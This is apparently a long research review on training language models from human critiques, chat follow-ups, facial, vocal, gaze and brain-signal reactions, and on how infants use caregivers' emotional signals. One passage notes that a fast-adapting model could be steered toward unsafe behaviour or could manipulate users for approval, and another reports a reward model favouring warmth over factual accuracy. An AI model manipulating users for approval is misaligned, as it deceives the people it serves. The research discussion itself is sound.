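Training with the critique gave an average accuracy 16.11 points higher than training with pass or fail, and 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution. Kara and Ersoy explain these gains using the marks the self-teacher gave to individual tokens. A reference solution usually takes a different route and uses different wording, so the self-teacher lowered the probability of nearly everything the learner wrote, including entire correct solutions. With the step-aligned critique, the marks stayed positive before the error and turned sharply negative around it. This depended on the critic repeating the correct steps. When it wrote only "This step is correct," the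 self-teacher marked correct steps down despite the approval.

This matters because few people write critiques in this form. The woman would not copy out the parts of the letter she liked. Developers might have another model turn her two sentences into a marked-up draft, but that model would have to guess which of the sentences she didn't mention were acceptable.

The experiment tested only 30 problems, so the 5.27 points amount to fewer than two problems. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result from any stage of training. The critic saw the reference solution, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting the same knowledge.

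Raw error messages are at the other extreme, because they often show that a program failed but not why. When Hübotter and colleagues gave the self-teacher only error messages, the trained model solved 39.9% of the programming problems. Adding one of the model's own successful attempts at the same problem, when one was available, raised this to 48.3%. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed only one attempt per problem, which removed the successful examples, and SDPO's performance fell substantially.

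The solution was to have the model write its own critique. After each failure, it explains which decision probably caused the error and adds any general lesson to a list that the self-teacher sees in later steps. It deletes lessons that have misled it at least as often as they helped. With these additions and no successful examples, the model recovered much of the lost accuracy on a task of labelling figures in financial filings. The full method, which also saves successful attempts, solved 36% of problems in an unfamiliar programming language, while a variant of SDPO solved under 1%. The learner wrote the explanations itself, so this gain did not come from a better-informed critic. The error messages already contained the information, but the model could use it only after working out what they implied.

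### Hints that the learner will not have

A self-teacher can also pass on habits that make sense only for a model that has the hint, a problem called *leakage*. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews research on self-distillation in mathematics up to August 2026. It describes how a self-teacher given the answer doesn't need to explore alternatives, so it lowers the probability of words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to do the same, although it still needs to explore. The review cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length lost up to 17% of their accuracy in this way.

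A rise in average accuracy can hide the damage. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation raised accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some of its rarer solutions.

Robert and Qader conclude that a hint helps only if the student could reconstruct it from the information it will have later. They rank final answers as the riskiest hints and error feedback among the safest. By the same test, a critique about mathematics is often safe, since a careful student could have found the error. A critique about a person's tastes is harder to reconstruct. For example, nothing in a user's new request for a condolence letter reveals that she dislikes exclamation marks. An assistant can learn this if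 it keeps a separate memory or set of weights for her, but a single model trained on everybody's comments may learn an average instead.

In a more damaging audit, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (October 2026), Qiu and Agarwal asked whether the hint was responsible for the gains. Their self-teachers were Qwen3 models of three sizes, which can reason at length before answering ("thinking on") or answer more directly ("thinking off"). Given a worked solution, the self-teachers solved between 41% and 64% of very hard problems, compared with 0–3% without it. But even with the solution, they correctly identified only 13–26% of the passages that contained an error in the student's work.

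Qiu and Agarwal then trained students with and without giving the self-teacher the solution, keeping everything else the same. The largest gains came when the self-teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. In that setup, students whose self-teachers saw only the problem did better than those whose self-teachers also saw the solution, by 15 points for the middle-sized model and 9 for the largest. The difference for the smallest model was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the learning that seemed to come from the hint came from the student picking up the benefits of longer reasoning.

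This audit tested worked solutions, not critiques, but it is relevant to Kara and Ersoy's results. They also turned thinking on for the self-teacher and off for the student, and they did not test a self-teacher that saw only the problem. Some of the 16-point advantage over pass-or-fail feedback may therefore come from the thinking mode. The 5-point advantage over reference solutions is more reliable because both conditions used the same thinking settings.

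Solutions were sometimes useful in the audit. In one setting, ordinary self-distillation left students 1.9–3.6 points worse than before training, but a modified method that filters out the signal that comes from the solution alone left them 0.7–1.9 points better. Robert and Qader also warn that small gains on these benchmarks can be misleading. One common test has only thirty questions, and two runs of the same model on it can differ by as much as fifteen points. Even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, which most of these experiments used.

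### Users' follow-up messages

People already write many critiques of AI systems in ordinary conversation, usually without thinking of them as training data. A user might, for example, tell a chatbot that its draft "reads like a birthday card." In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of the messages asked for another attempt and said something about what to change, while only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, such requests made up 83% of users' messages.

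A system trained only on praise would have little to learn from. Corrections are also a skewed sample, since people who are satisfied or have given up tend to write nothing.

Jin and colleagues turned the messages into training data in two ways. In *user-guided rewrites*, a model revises the answer that the user complained about, and the revision is labelled as preferred to the original. In *user-based rewards*, the model summarises a user's past conversations in a short profile and writes 64 answers to a new request, and a reward model chooses the best and worst for someone with that profile. Both methods then use Direct Preference Optimization, with the profile included in the prompt. The critique affects which answers the model is trained to favour, but its words don't enter the final training step.

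Jin and colleagues held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users for testing. OpenAI's o3 model compared new answers with ChatGPT's original ones and judged which were better personalised to the user. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, won 38% of these comparisons. Trained with user-guided rewrites and a profile of the user, it won 62.5%. A control version, trained on rewrites of the same answers made without the users' complaints, won 54.6%, so about 8 points of the 24.5-point gain came from what users had said.

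Ten people also compared answers and preferred those from the two trained models to the starting model's 73% and 74% of the time. This is some of the most direct human evidence on critique training, although the ten were judging on behalf of strangers. In a separate test, simulated users pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong without saying how to fix it. Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

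The method relied heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded a rewrite if the reward model scored it below the original, and they removed other low-quality examples. Without these filters, the overall gain in the user test fell from about 23 points to 2.5. Some filtering makes sense because some users' feedback was harmful or contradicted their earlier requests. But filtering this way also lets the reward model override what users say. Giving it each user's profile should help, yet it could still reject good feedback that reflected an unusual value it had never learned to recognise.

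In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used SDPO without a reward model, taking the user's next message as the feedback. They trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a set that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score also rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following precise instructions, and from 13.7% to 16.2% on creative writing. A smaller Qwen3 model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on difficult mathematics and coding requests.

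When Kleine Buening and colleagues used a random selection of conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on the first two tests. The marks on individual tokens help explain why the irrelevant messages did little harm. A request to make an email more formal led to strong negative marks on words like "Hey". When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the marks on the email stayed close to zero, because the new message gave the self-teacher no reason to write the email differently.

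Their personalisation results are more striking but come from simulated users. One language model played a person who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted.

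A model that adapts this quickly will also adapt to users who want something harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the reward function of whoever is talking to the model. They acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Both this and the reverse problem, in which a system manipulates its users for approval, are possible because the learner takes each reaction at face value.

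### How much of the evidence concerns values

Most of these experiments measured skills, and software or other language models supplied much of the feedback.

| Study | Source of the feedback | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Correct answers in mathematics and science |
| Song and colleagues | A large Qwen3 model | Correct answers to puzzles and mathematics; model-judged writing |
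| Hübotter and colleagues | Software that runs the code; the learner's own successes | Programs that pass tests; correct answers in science |
| Kara and Ersoy | A larger language model | Correct answers in mathematics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Software and the learner's own explanations | Programs that pass tests; correct labels |
| Jin and colleagues | ChatGPT users; simulated users for mathematics | Judgments by a language model and ten people; standard benchmarks |
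| Kleine Buening and colleagues | ChatGPT users; simulated users for personalisation | Standard benchmarks; judgments by language models |

Mathematics and code make good test cases because anyone can check the answers, but they also make critiques look more dependable than they would be for values. Competent critics of a proof should all object to the same step, while two people who dislike the same condolence letter may object for opposite reasons without either being mistaken. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO would improve alignment in open-ended writing. Kleine Buening and colleagues later found gains on general requests, which suggest that it can, slightly.

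The two studies of real users come closest to human values, but the preferences they recovered look mostly like taste. Jin and colleagues examined how expert, detailed, serious and structured 5,000 users wanted answers to be. About 85% preferred a serious tone and 5% a casual one. Kleine Buening and colleagues' first simulated user had preferences about length, tone and difficulty. An assistant could satisfy all of these preferences without understanding why people shouldn't hurry someone who is grieving.

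Some WildChat users must have objected that an answer was dishonest, cruel or unfair. Neither study separated those objections from complaints about length and format, or tested whether a model that learned from such an objection would behave differently in another kind of situation. Existing methods could test this. People could correct condolence letters and give their reasons, and developers could train one copy of a model on the comments and another on the same people's choices between drafts. Both copies would advise on something else, such as whether to invite Ruth to a party, and the people who wrote the comments would judge the advice. A third copy, trained with a self-teacher that saw no comments, would show how much of any improvement came from the comments.

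## Learning from faces, voices and other unplanned reactions

Most people who dislike an answer never write a comment about it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give even simple feedback such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. But people wince, sigh and laugh at what they read, and a device with a camera and microphone could record these reactions without asking them to do anything.

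Affective cues like these can arise in three ways:

- The woman frowns at the camera on purpose, to teach the assistant that its draft is bad.
- She winces at the promise of brighter days without giving the assistant a thought.
- She winces because she has burnt her tongue on her tea.

The deliberate frown is like a button press because she chose it and wants the assistant to act on it. The wince at the letter is evidence of what she thinks, though she didn't mean it as a message. The wince at the tea may look the same on camera, but an assistant that learns from it will learn something false.

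### What a laugh could mean

Suppose the next draft mentions Tom's long war with his lawnmower, and the woman laughs.

| Why she laughed | What would point to this | What the assistant should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The line is funny and true to Tom | She laughs as she reaches it, then leaves it in | Keep the line |
| The line is absurd in a condolence letter | She laughs, then deletes it | Drop the line |
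| The assistant has repeated a mistake | She has already corrected it twice | Fix the mistake |
| The line brought back a memory | She stops reading, and her voice wavers | Ask her about it |
| Her son said something in the next room | She is looking away from the screen | Ignore the laugh |

Most of the useful evidence comes from outside the laugh. Suppose she is equally likely to like or dislike a draft, and laughs at 30% of the drafts she likes and 20% of those she dislikes. After a laugh, the chance that she likes the draft is

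$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.6$$

On average, knowing whether she laughed provides about 0.01 bits of information about whether she likes the draft, while asking her could provide a whole bit.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They had a neural network learn from examples what each expression meant, rather than deciding this in advance.

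### The EMPATHIC framework

The method has four steps.

1. **Record reactions.** Seventeen people each watched three rounds of a game in which a self-driving taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The taxi followed a mediocre route fixed in advance. The viewers' pay depended on its score, so they had a reason to care. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a machine would learn from them.
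2. **Learn what the reactions mean.** Software measured the movements of each viewer's face and head. A neural network then learned to predict from a short stretch of these movements which of the three events had occurred. It received no information about the game itself, so that it could later work on other tasks.
3. **Rank behaviours.** Given a viewer's reactions to a new round, the system worked out which ranking of the three events would best explain them.
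4. **Try a new task.** The system used the same network to judge a robot arm sorting objects for recycling.

In the third step, the system ranked the events better than chance (p = 0.002). Six of the researchers tried the same task by eye, with the game's objects disguised. On average, they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Their individual scores ranged from 41% to 78%.

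Ten new people then watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their live reactions. The taxi did better than random driving in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it came to favour a ranking that led to the best possible driving. For the recycling task, 14 of the original viewers watched the robot arm put cans or other objects in the bin. The system ranked eight sequences of the arm's actions by how positive the viewers' reactions were. Its ranking correlated at 0.70 with the true one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

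This is good evidence that untrained people's faces carry some usable information. But no test combined new people with a new task. The 0.70 also came from pooling many faces, while the woman's assistant would have only hers. The viewers sat in an isolated room and watched the agent closely, so most of their expressions were probably reactions to it. They all wanted money, so the system only had to recognise good and bad news and didn't have to find out what each person cared about.

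### Posed and unposed faces

The largest early study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, took place in an Amsterdam science museum. Visitors aged 6 to 72 used key presses to train a TAMER agent to play a Super Mario game while a camera filmed them. Only the key presses trained the agent, but the researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would too. They also showed some visitors a leaderboard comparing them with their family or friends.

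With usable data from 498 people, the team trained a network to predict from two seconds of video whether the person was pressing the key for approval or disapproval. They tested it on people who were not in its training data.

| Condition | Correct guesses |
| --- | --- |
| Key presses only | 66% |
| Told that faces would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Told that faces would count, with leaderboard | 78% |

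Random guesses were right about half the time. People who posed were easier to read, but the leaderboard helped slightly more than the instruction did, perhaps because people who care about the result show their reactions more.

The team then simulated learning from faces by replacing each recorded key press with the network's prediction. In the first three conditions, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the last condition, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on perfect predictions, in a game where finishing a level earns 100. The network's task was also made easier because it analysed only the moments when someone pressed a key, so it never had to distinguish smiles about Mario from other smiles.

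### How much a face shows

Software for recognising facial expressions can score up to 96.8% on standard tests, but these tests mostly use clear, exaggerated expressions. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in a setting closer to ordinary life. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, or said too much or too little. After each exchange, they pressed a button to record whether the robot had made a mistake. They reported one in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges.

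The researchers trained several models to detect these moments from video of people's faces. They measured how often a model ranked an exchange with a mistake above one without. The best model scored 0.48, while guessing would score 0.5. The same approach scored 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could detect confusion when people showed it.

Human judges did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly, although answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. They also agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. The people in the videos had noticed the mistakes, since they pressed the button, but their faces often didn't show it.

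People may have seen no need to frown when they had a button to press, and the robot never responded to frowns. The study also tested whether faces reveal that someone has noticed a mistake, which is a narrower question than whether they reveal emotion. Still, the result is a serious problem for feedback from faces, because better software won't help if people don't frown.

Reactions also differ between people. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) trained models that detected repeated robot errors across different interactions with the same person, but did not test them on new people. Such a system might have to learn how each user's face reacts to errors before it could use those reactions as feedback.

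### Tone of voice

Many voice assistants now process sound directly instead of working from a transcript, so they could in principle use a speaker's tone. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight such models on 353 spoken tasks, including mathematics problems and science questions. A speech synthesiser produced four versions of each task, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. The models had to label the tone of voice and ignore the words.

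When only the voice sounded frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. Ten people listened to excerpts from some of these clips, mixed with neutral ones, and judged 65% of them correctly, while the models scored 48–50% on the same excerpts. When only the words expressed frustration, the models labelled the tone as frustrated in 40–75% of clips, despite their instructions.

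Seven of the eight models could detect strong emotion, labelling 73–100% of clips of actors' angry voices as frustrated. The researchers could examine the internal activity of two models. In the audio-processing layers, a simple classifier could tell the milder frustrated voice from the neutral one about two-thirds of the time. By the point where the models gave their answers, the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 61% in one model and to chance in the other, so some of the information reached the models but went unused.

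The voices were synthetic, and real frustration may sound different. But *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering* (Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter, 2025) found a similar pattern with natural speech. Models trained only on *prosody*, which includes the rhythm and melody of speech, answered questions reasonably well, but models that were also given the words relied mostly on the words. So if the woman says "Fine, send it" in a weary voice, an assistant will probably register only her approval.

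*Sympatheia* (Dindar, 2026) presents a voice assistant that adapts its replies to emotion in the user's speech. Because everyday speech often gives weak or ambiguous cues, the assistant can also use estimates from faces or bodily signals. This may make its replies more considerate without teaching it what the user wants. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) instead turns emotion into a reward, scoring a reply by whether the user's next emotion is better than it would have been after other replies. But a program simulates the user and supplies the emotions, so the system doesn't have to detect them in a real person.

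### Gaze and mouse movements

When someone winces at a letter, the direction of their gaze might show which line caused it. Chang and colleagues had 59 online workers question chatbots while a webcam estimated where they were looking and the website recorded their mouse movements. For 695 questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose one.

Reward models that used only the text predicted these choices correctly about 55% of the time. Adding gaze and mouse data raised this to 64%. Adding only mouse data gave 63%, and adding only gaze data gave 61%. People tended to spend longer on answers they preferred and to read more of them, and they had to move the mouse to scroll through long ones. However, Chang and colleagues used the full dataset to pick the most useful measurements, including the choices they later used for testing, which may have inflated these figures. When the models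 used all the measurements instead, accuracy was 61%.

They also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers out of 10. Predictions from mouse data improved the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. Adding gaze reduced the improvement to 0.19, possibly because the webcam data was noisy. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as spread around the point where a person is looking, and reports that this predicts preferences better than its baseline.

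Reading time is as easy to misinterpret as response time. The woman may linger on "brighter days" because she likes the phrase or because she can't believe the assistant wrote it. Workers' reading habits also varied widely, and some barely read the answers.

### Brain signals

People have less control over their brain activity than over their facial expressions. When someone notices an error, the brain produces an *error-related potential*, which electrodes on the scalp can detect through electroencephalography (EEG). In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. An arm trained with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded 54% of the time, and one rewarded only for finishing the task and penalized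 for collisions never succeeded.

The brain signals came from recordings of 12 people watching a different robot. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from noisy error signals, but not that it learned how those people wanted the simulated arm to move. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning, using a seven-jointed arm.

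Error signals come only after a mistake, which may be too late for a self-driving car. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) instead predicts the brain's response from images of the scene and uses the prediction as part of the reward.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to detect whether people were satisfied with generated images, with the aim of helping those who can't easily speak or type. Ten healthy volunteers judged 130 images each, and the best model was about 81% accurate at predicting their satisfaction from their EEG. The researchers had excluded images that a volunteer rated differently on a second look, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

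In Zhang and colleagues' full system, an EEG signal of dissatisfaction makes another model rewrite the image request and try again. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. But the researchers compared the final images only with first attempts, so extra attempts may explain much of the gain. The EEG signal also never indicated what was wrong, so the other model had to work that out from the image and the request.

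Some researchers hope to get more detailed feedback from brain activity. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training models on activity in brain regions involved in valuing things, using eye tracking to match that activity to parts of an answer. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) uses fNIRS, which measures brain activity with light, to estimate how well an agent is performing. The paper calls this a first step, and some of its models need calibration data from each person.

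### What a reaction adds to a sentence

These cues are appealing mainly because they take no effort from the user. In the museum study, trainers pressed the keys often at first and then much less, whereas faces keep moving. A wince can also come within a moment of the line that caused it, though Cui and colleagues warn that reactions have variable delays and sometimes begin before the event. Some expressions last less than half a second.

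The idea that people can't help reacting is less convincing for faces, because Janssens and colleagues could detect so little in them. Where it is true, it creates a privacy problem. The woman chooses what to disclose in a written comment, but a camera or an EEG cap might record a reaction she would have kept to herself. Cui and colleagues worry that companies or campaigns could secretly record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages, infer their beliefs and make the messages more persuasive. They also warn that a system may misread people from groups that are poorly represented in its training data, and cite research on cultural differences in how people recognise expressions. Someone who knows they are being recorded could also fake a reaction.

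Most of these systems extract little more than "good" or "bad" from a reaction, so a video of a face isn't necessarily a richer signal than a click, even though it contains far more data. Even a deliberate reaction may mainly reflect an answer's tone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users of Meta's assistant would give a "love" reaction. The model favoured warm, empathetic messages and farewells, and was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

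Reactions are more useful alongside words. A weary tone can show that "Fine, send it" means she has given up, and a laugh can show that "You can't say that about Tom" is affectionate. Reactions can also suggest how strongly she feels about a fault she has named. From a wince alone, the assistant can't tell whether to change the letter's length, its tone or its last line. It also can't learn the principle behind her objection, which it would need for a different letter.

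None of these experiments tested whether a system could learn a value from affective cues. People reacted to lost points, clumsy conversation and badly drawn images. But the woman might wince at "brighter days" before she could explain what was wrong with it, and the assistant could use that reaction as a cue to ask. Janssens and colleagues similarly suggest that robots should invite feedback when they need it. If the assistant asks whether the ending feels right, she may realise that she doesn't want anyone to hurry Ruth. If she winced because of the tea, she can say so before the assistant learns the wrong lesson.

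## Which caregiver signals infants use

Software learns little from adults' faces, partly because adults' expressions often reveal little. But a one-year-old still has to rely on faces, voices and gestures to find out what other people think of a strange dog, a steep step or her own behaviour.

Psychologists call one form of this *social referencing*, which *Young Infants' Neural Processing of Objects Is Affected by Eye Gaze Direction* defines as the ability to look for social signals and use them to adjust one's behaviour in new or ambiguous situations. For example, a baby meets a dog, looks at her father, sees him smile and reaches out to pat the dog. Some researchers count only signals that the infant looked for, while others include those an adult offers unasked. Either way, the infant has to work out what the adult is reacting to and how far to trust that reaction over what she sees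 for herself.

### The visual cliff

A *visual cliff* is a glass-topped table with a patterned surface directly beneath the glass on one half and lower down on the other, so a crawling infant sees a drop but can't fall. *Maternal Emotional Signaling* (Sorce, 1985) reported the classic experiment, in which 12-month-olds faced a drop that looked 30 cm deep while their mothers stood on the far side and silently posed a happy or fearful face. 74% of the infants crossed when the mother looked happy, and none crossed when she looked fearful.

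The result is famous because a facial expression alone seems to have determined whether a baby crossed a cliff. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) gives several reasons to doubt this. The experiment used only one height, which was probably not ambiguous for most of the infants. The largest drop that 12-month-old crawlers can manage varies from 6 to 23 cm, and they avoid a real drop of 30 cm. Each infant had only one trial, so no infant saw both faces. A mother's frozen expression may also have upset the infants, which could explain why 40% of them dropped out. Most of the infants didn't look at their mothers before crossing.

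The most serious problem is that glass covered the drop, so infants could crawl over the edge without falling. Of the 17 infants whose mothers looked fearful, 11 went over the edge and then turned back. The fearful face may have kept them from reaching their mothers, but at a real cliff they would have fallen. The researchers still counted them as having avoided the cliff.

### Slopes and real drop-offs

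Karasik and colleagues describe earlier experiments that avoided these problems by using a real slope, adjustable from flat to 50°. An experimenter stayed beside the infant to catch her if she fell. The researchers first found the steepest slope each infant could manage. The infant's mother then encouraged or discouraged her on slopes below, at and above that limit. Mothers could use any words, gestures and expressions they liked.

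Eighteen-month-olds with several months' practice at walking followed their mothers' advice only on slopes near the limit of what they could walk down. They walked down gentle slopes even when their mothers told them to stop, and refused to walk down steep ones even when their mothers called them. When the infants wore slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they followed advice on gentle slopes too.

This is roughly how a learner should combine a signal with what she already knows. Suppose a mother encourages her daughter on 80% of safe slopes and 20% of unsafe ones, and discourages her on the rest. If the girl thinks a slope has a 50% chance of being safe, encouragement raises that to 80% and discouragement lowers it to 20%. If she thinks it is 99% likely to be safe, discouragement lowers that only to about 96%, and if she thinks it is 1% likely, encouragement raises that only to about 4%. The mother's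 advice is equally reliable in all these cases, but it should change the girl's decision only when she is unsure.

Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) report the same pattern with objects. An adult's emotional signal affects how infants treat an ambiguous object, but has little or no effect when they can easily judge the object themselves. Repacholi and Meltzoff conclude that infants aren't simply catching the adult's mood, because an adult's fear would then put them off unambiguous objects too.

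Karasik and colleagues then tested 30 infants on a real drop-off, adjustable from 0 to 90 cm. They again found each infant's limit first, which took about 44 trials per infant. The mothers then encouraged or discouraged their infants at five heights: 1 cm, 6 cm below the infant's limit, the limit itself, 6 cm above it, and 90 cm.

| Infants | Average experience | Average limit | Heights where the mother's message changed whether they crawled or walked |
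| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 crawlers, 12 months old | 4.3 months of crawling | 12 cm | At the limit and 6 cm below it |
| 10 new walkers, 12 months old | 1.4 months of walking | 5 cm | At the limit and at 90 cm |
| 9 walkers, 18 months old | 5.4 months of walking | 16 cm | At the limit |

The experienced infants rarely tried to crawl or walk over drops above their limit, whether their mothers encouraged or discouraged them. The new walkers often tried, and walked off the 90 cm cliff on 45% of trials with encouragement and 30% with discouragement. At 6 cm above their limit, they tried on 55% of trials with encouragement and 64% with discouragement, so the warnings didn't reduce attempts at that height.

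The new walkers had noticed the warnings, since infants in all three groups hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them. Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers fail to recognise that they don't know what to do. These infants were wrongly confident, so they made little use of their mothers' advice. Similarly, the robot that misread "go round the rug" couldn't learn from later feedback because its confidence in its conclusion was too high.

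Experience with one way of moving also seems to help little with another. The new walkers had been crawling for about three and a half months before the test, almost as long as the crawlers had. A press release from the Society for Research in Child Development describes a related study in which infants who had learned to avoid a drop while crawling didn't apply this when walking. They seem to learn the limits of their crawling or walking rather than a general rule about heights.

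In the drop-off experiment, the researchers told mothers to ignore the height of the drop, so a mother would warn her child about a 1 cm step and also encourage the child to go over a 90 cm cliff. Infants had good reason to discount advice that was unrelated to the danger. They may trust their mothers more at home, where warnings usually signal real danger.

The 18-month-olds also interpreted their mothers' words more broadly than they had to. On most trials, mothers said something general, such as "Come on" or "No, stop", and they never suggested another way down. When mothers encouraged them at drops too high to walk down, these infants often sat and slid or went backwards on their bellies, apparently taking "Come on" to mean that their mothers wanted them at the bottom. When mothers discouraged them, they were more likely to stay put. New walkers who heard the same words mostly just walked.

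### Face and voice

The mothers in these experiments used their faces, voices and hands together, so the results can't show which of these the infants relied on. *Is visual reference necessary?* (2004) reports an experiment in which mothers encouraged twelve-month-olds to cross a visual cliff using their face, their voice or both. The infants crossed faster when they heard the voice, with or without the face, than when they only saw the face. One advantage of a voice is that an infant can hear it while watching where she puts her hands.

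But these mothers gave only encouragement, so the experiment didn't compare face and voice for warnings, which infants seem to respond to more. As Repacholi and Meltzoff note in another paper, 12-month-olds are slower to touch an object, or touch it less, after an adult shows fear of it. They often treat a neutral expression much like a happy one.

Infants respond to tone of voice by five months of age. In *Approval and disapproval* (1993), 120 five-month-olds heard approving and prohibiting phrases. When the speakers talked the way adults talk to babies, the infants smiled more at the approving phrases in English, nonsense English, German and Italian, though not in Japanese. They couldn't have understood the German or Italian, so they must have been responding to the sound. But the differences were small, and the infants didn't consistently look longer towards either kind of phrase.

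An infant can smile at a pleasant voice without knowing what the voice is about. *The role of intersensory redundancy in the emergence of social referencing* (2012) tested whether infants aged five and a half months could connect a person's emotion with its object. They watched films in which a woman reacted happily to one toy and unhappily to another. Only infants who could both see and hear her noticed when the emotion paired with a toy changed. Voice and face together seem to have helped them connect the emotion with the toy.

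Experiments have given conflicting results on when infants can use the connection between an adult's emotion and its object to guide their own behaviour. Mumme and Fernald found that 12-month-olds avoided a toy after seeing a filmed adult react badly to it, but 10-month-olds didn't. In *An Examination of Referential and Affect Specificity with Five Emotions in Infancy*, Martin, Maza and colleagues found that infants of 16 to 18 months linked an actress's emotion to the right one of two objects, while those of 12 to 14 months didn't. This second study tested only 20 infants in each age group. Some one-year-olds may therefore understand that an adult dislikes something before they can reliably tell what it is, and an AI assistant that sees its user wince has the same difficulty identifying the cause.

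Body movement alone seems to be a weaker signal. Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, showed 54 infants videos of an actor putting toys in a box with her face out of view. She moved one toy in a way that adults had judged happy and another in a way they had judged fearful or disgusted. When the infants could play with the toys, they looked more at the happily moved one, but they touched both for equally long and were no more likely to reach for one first than the other.

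Infants can also learn from how adults react to other people. Rutkowska and colleagues cite a study by Repacholi and others in which 15-month-olds hesitated to do something after seeing an adult get angry with someone else for doing it. This ability is useful because it lets infants learn some social rules without breaking them first.

### Surprise as information

Most of these studies used happy, fearful or angry signals, which a learner could treat as rewards and punishments. But surprise is neither praise nor blame, and in *Expecting the Unexpected*, Wu, Merrick and Gweon (2024) asked whether infants could learn from it.

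The researchers tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter showed each infant a box of balls, for example 95% red and 5% white. She covered her eyes and appeared to move one ball from the box to a small container. She then seemed to peek inside and looked either surprised or mildly pleased before showing the infant the ball. The researchers had loaded the container in advance and blocked the experimenter's view of the ball, so she couldn't give away its colour by accident.

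Infants generally look longer at things they don't expect. Without any sign of surprise from the experimenter, they should look longer at a white ball. But a surprised face is a clue that the ball is white. Suppose the experimenter would look surprised at 80% of white balls and only 2% of red ones. After she looks surprised, the chance of a white ball rises from 5% to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.68$$

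An infant who reasons this way should now find a red ball more surprising than a white one.

The clearest results came from 64 infants who saw two unsurprised trials followed by two surprised ones. They looked longer at the rare colour after the unsurprised face and at the common colour after the surprised face. Another 64 infants saw the surprised trials first and showed no preference in either condition across all four trials. Wu and colleagues suspect that the surprised face was so striking that it disrupted the later trials.

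Looking only at each infant's first trial avoids that problem. On those trials, infants looked longer at the rare colour after an unsurprised face but showed no reliable difference after a surprised one. There is therefore stronger evidence that another person's surprise weakens infants' usual expectation than that it reverses the expectation.

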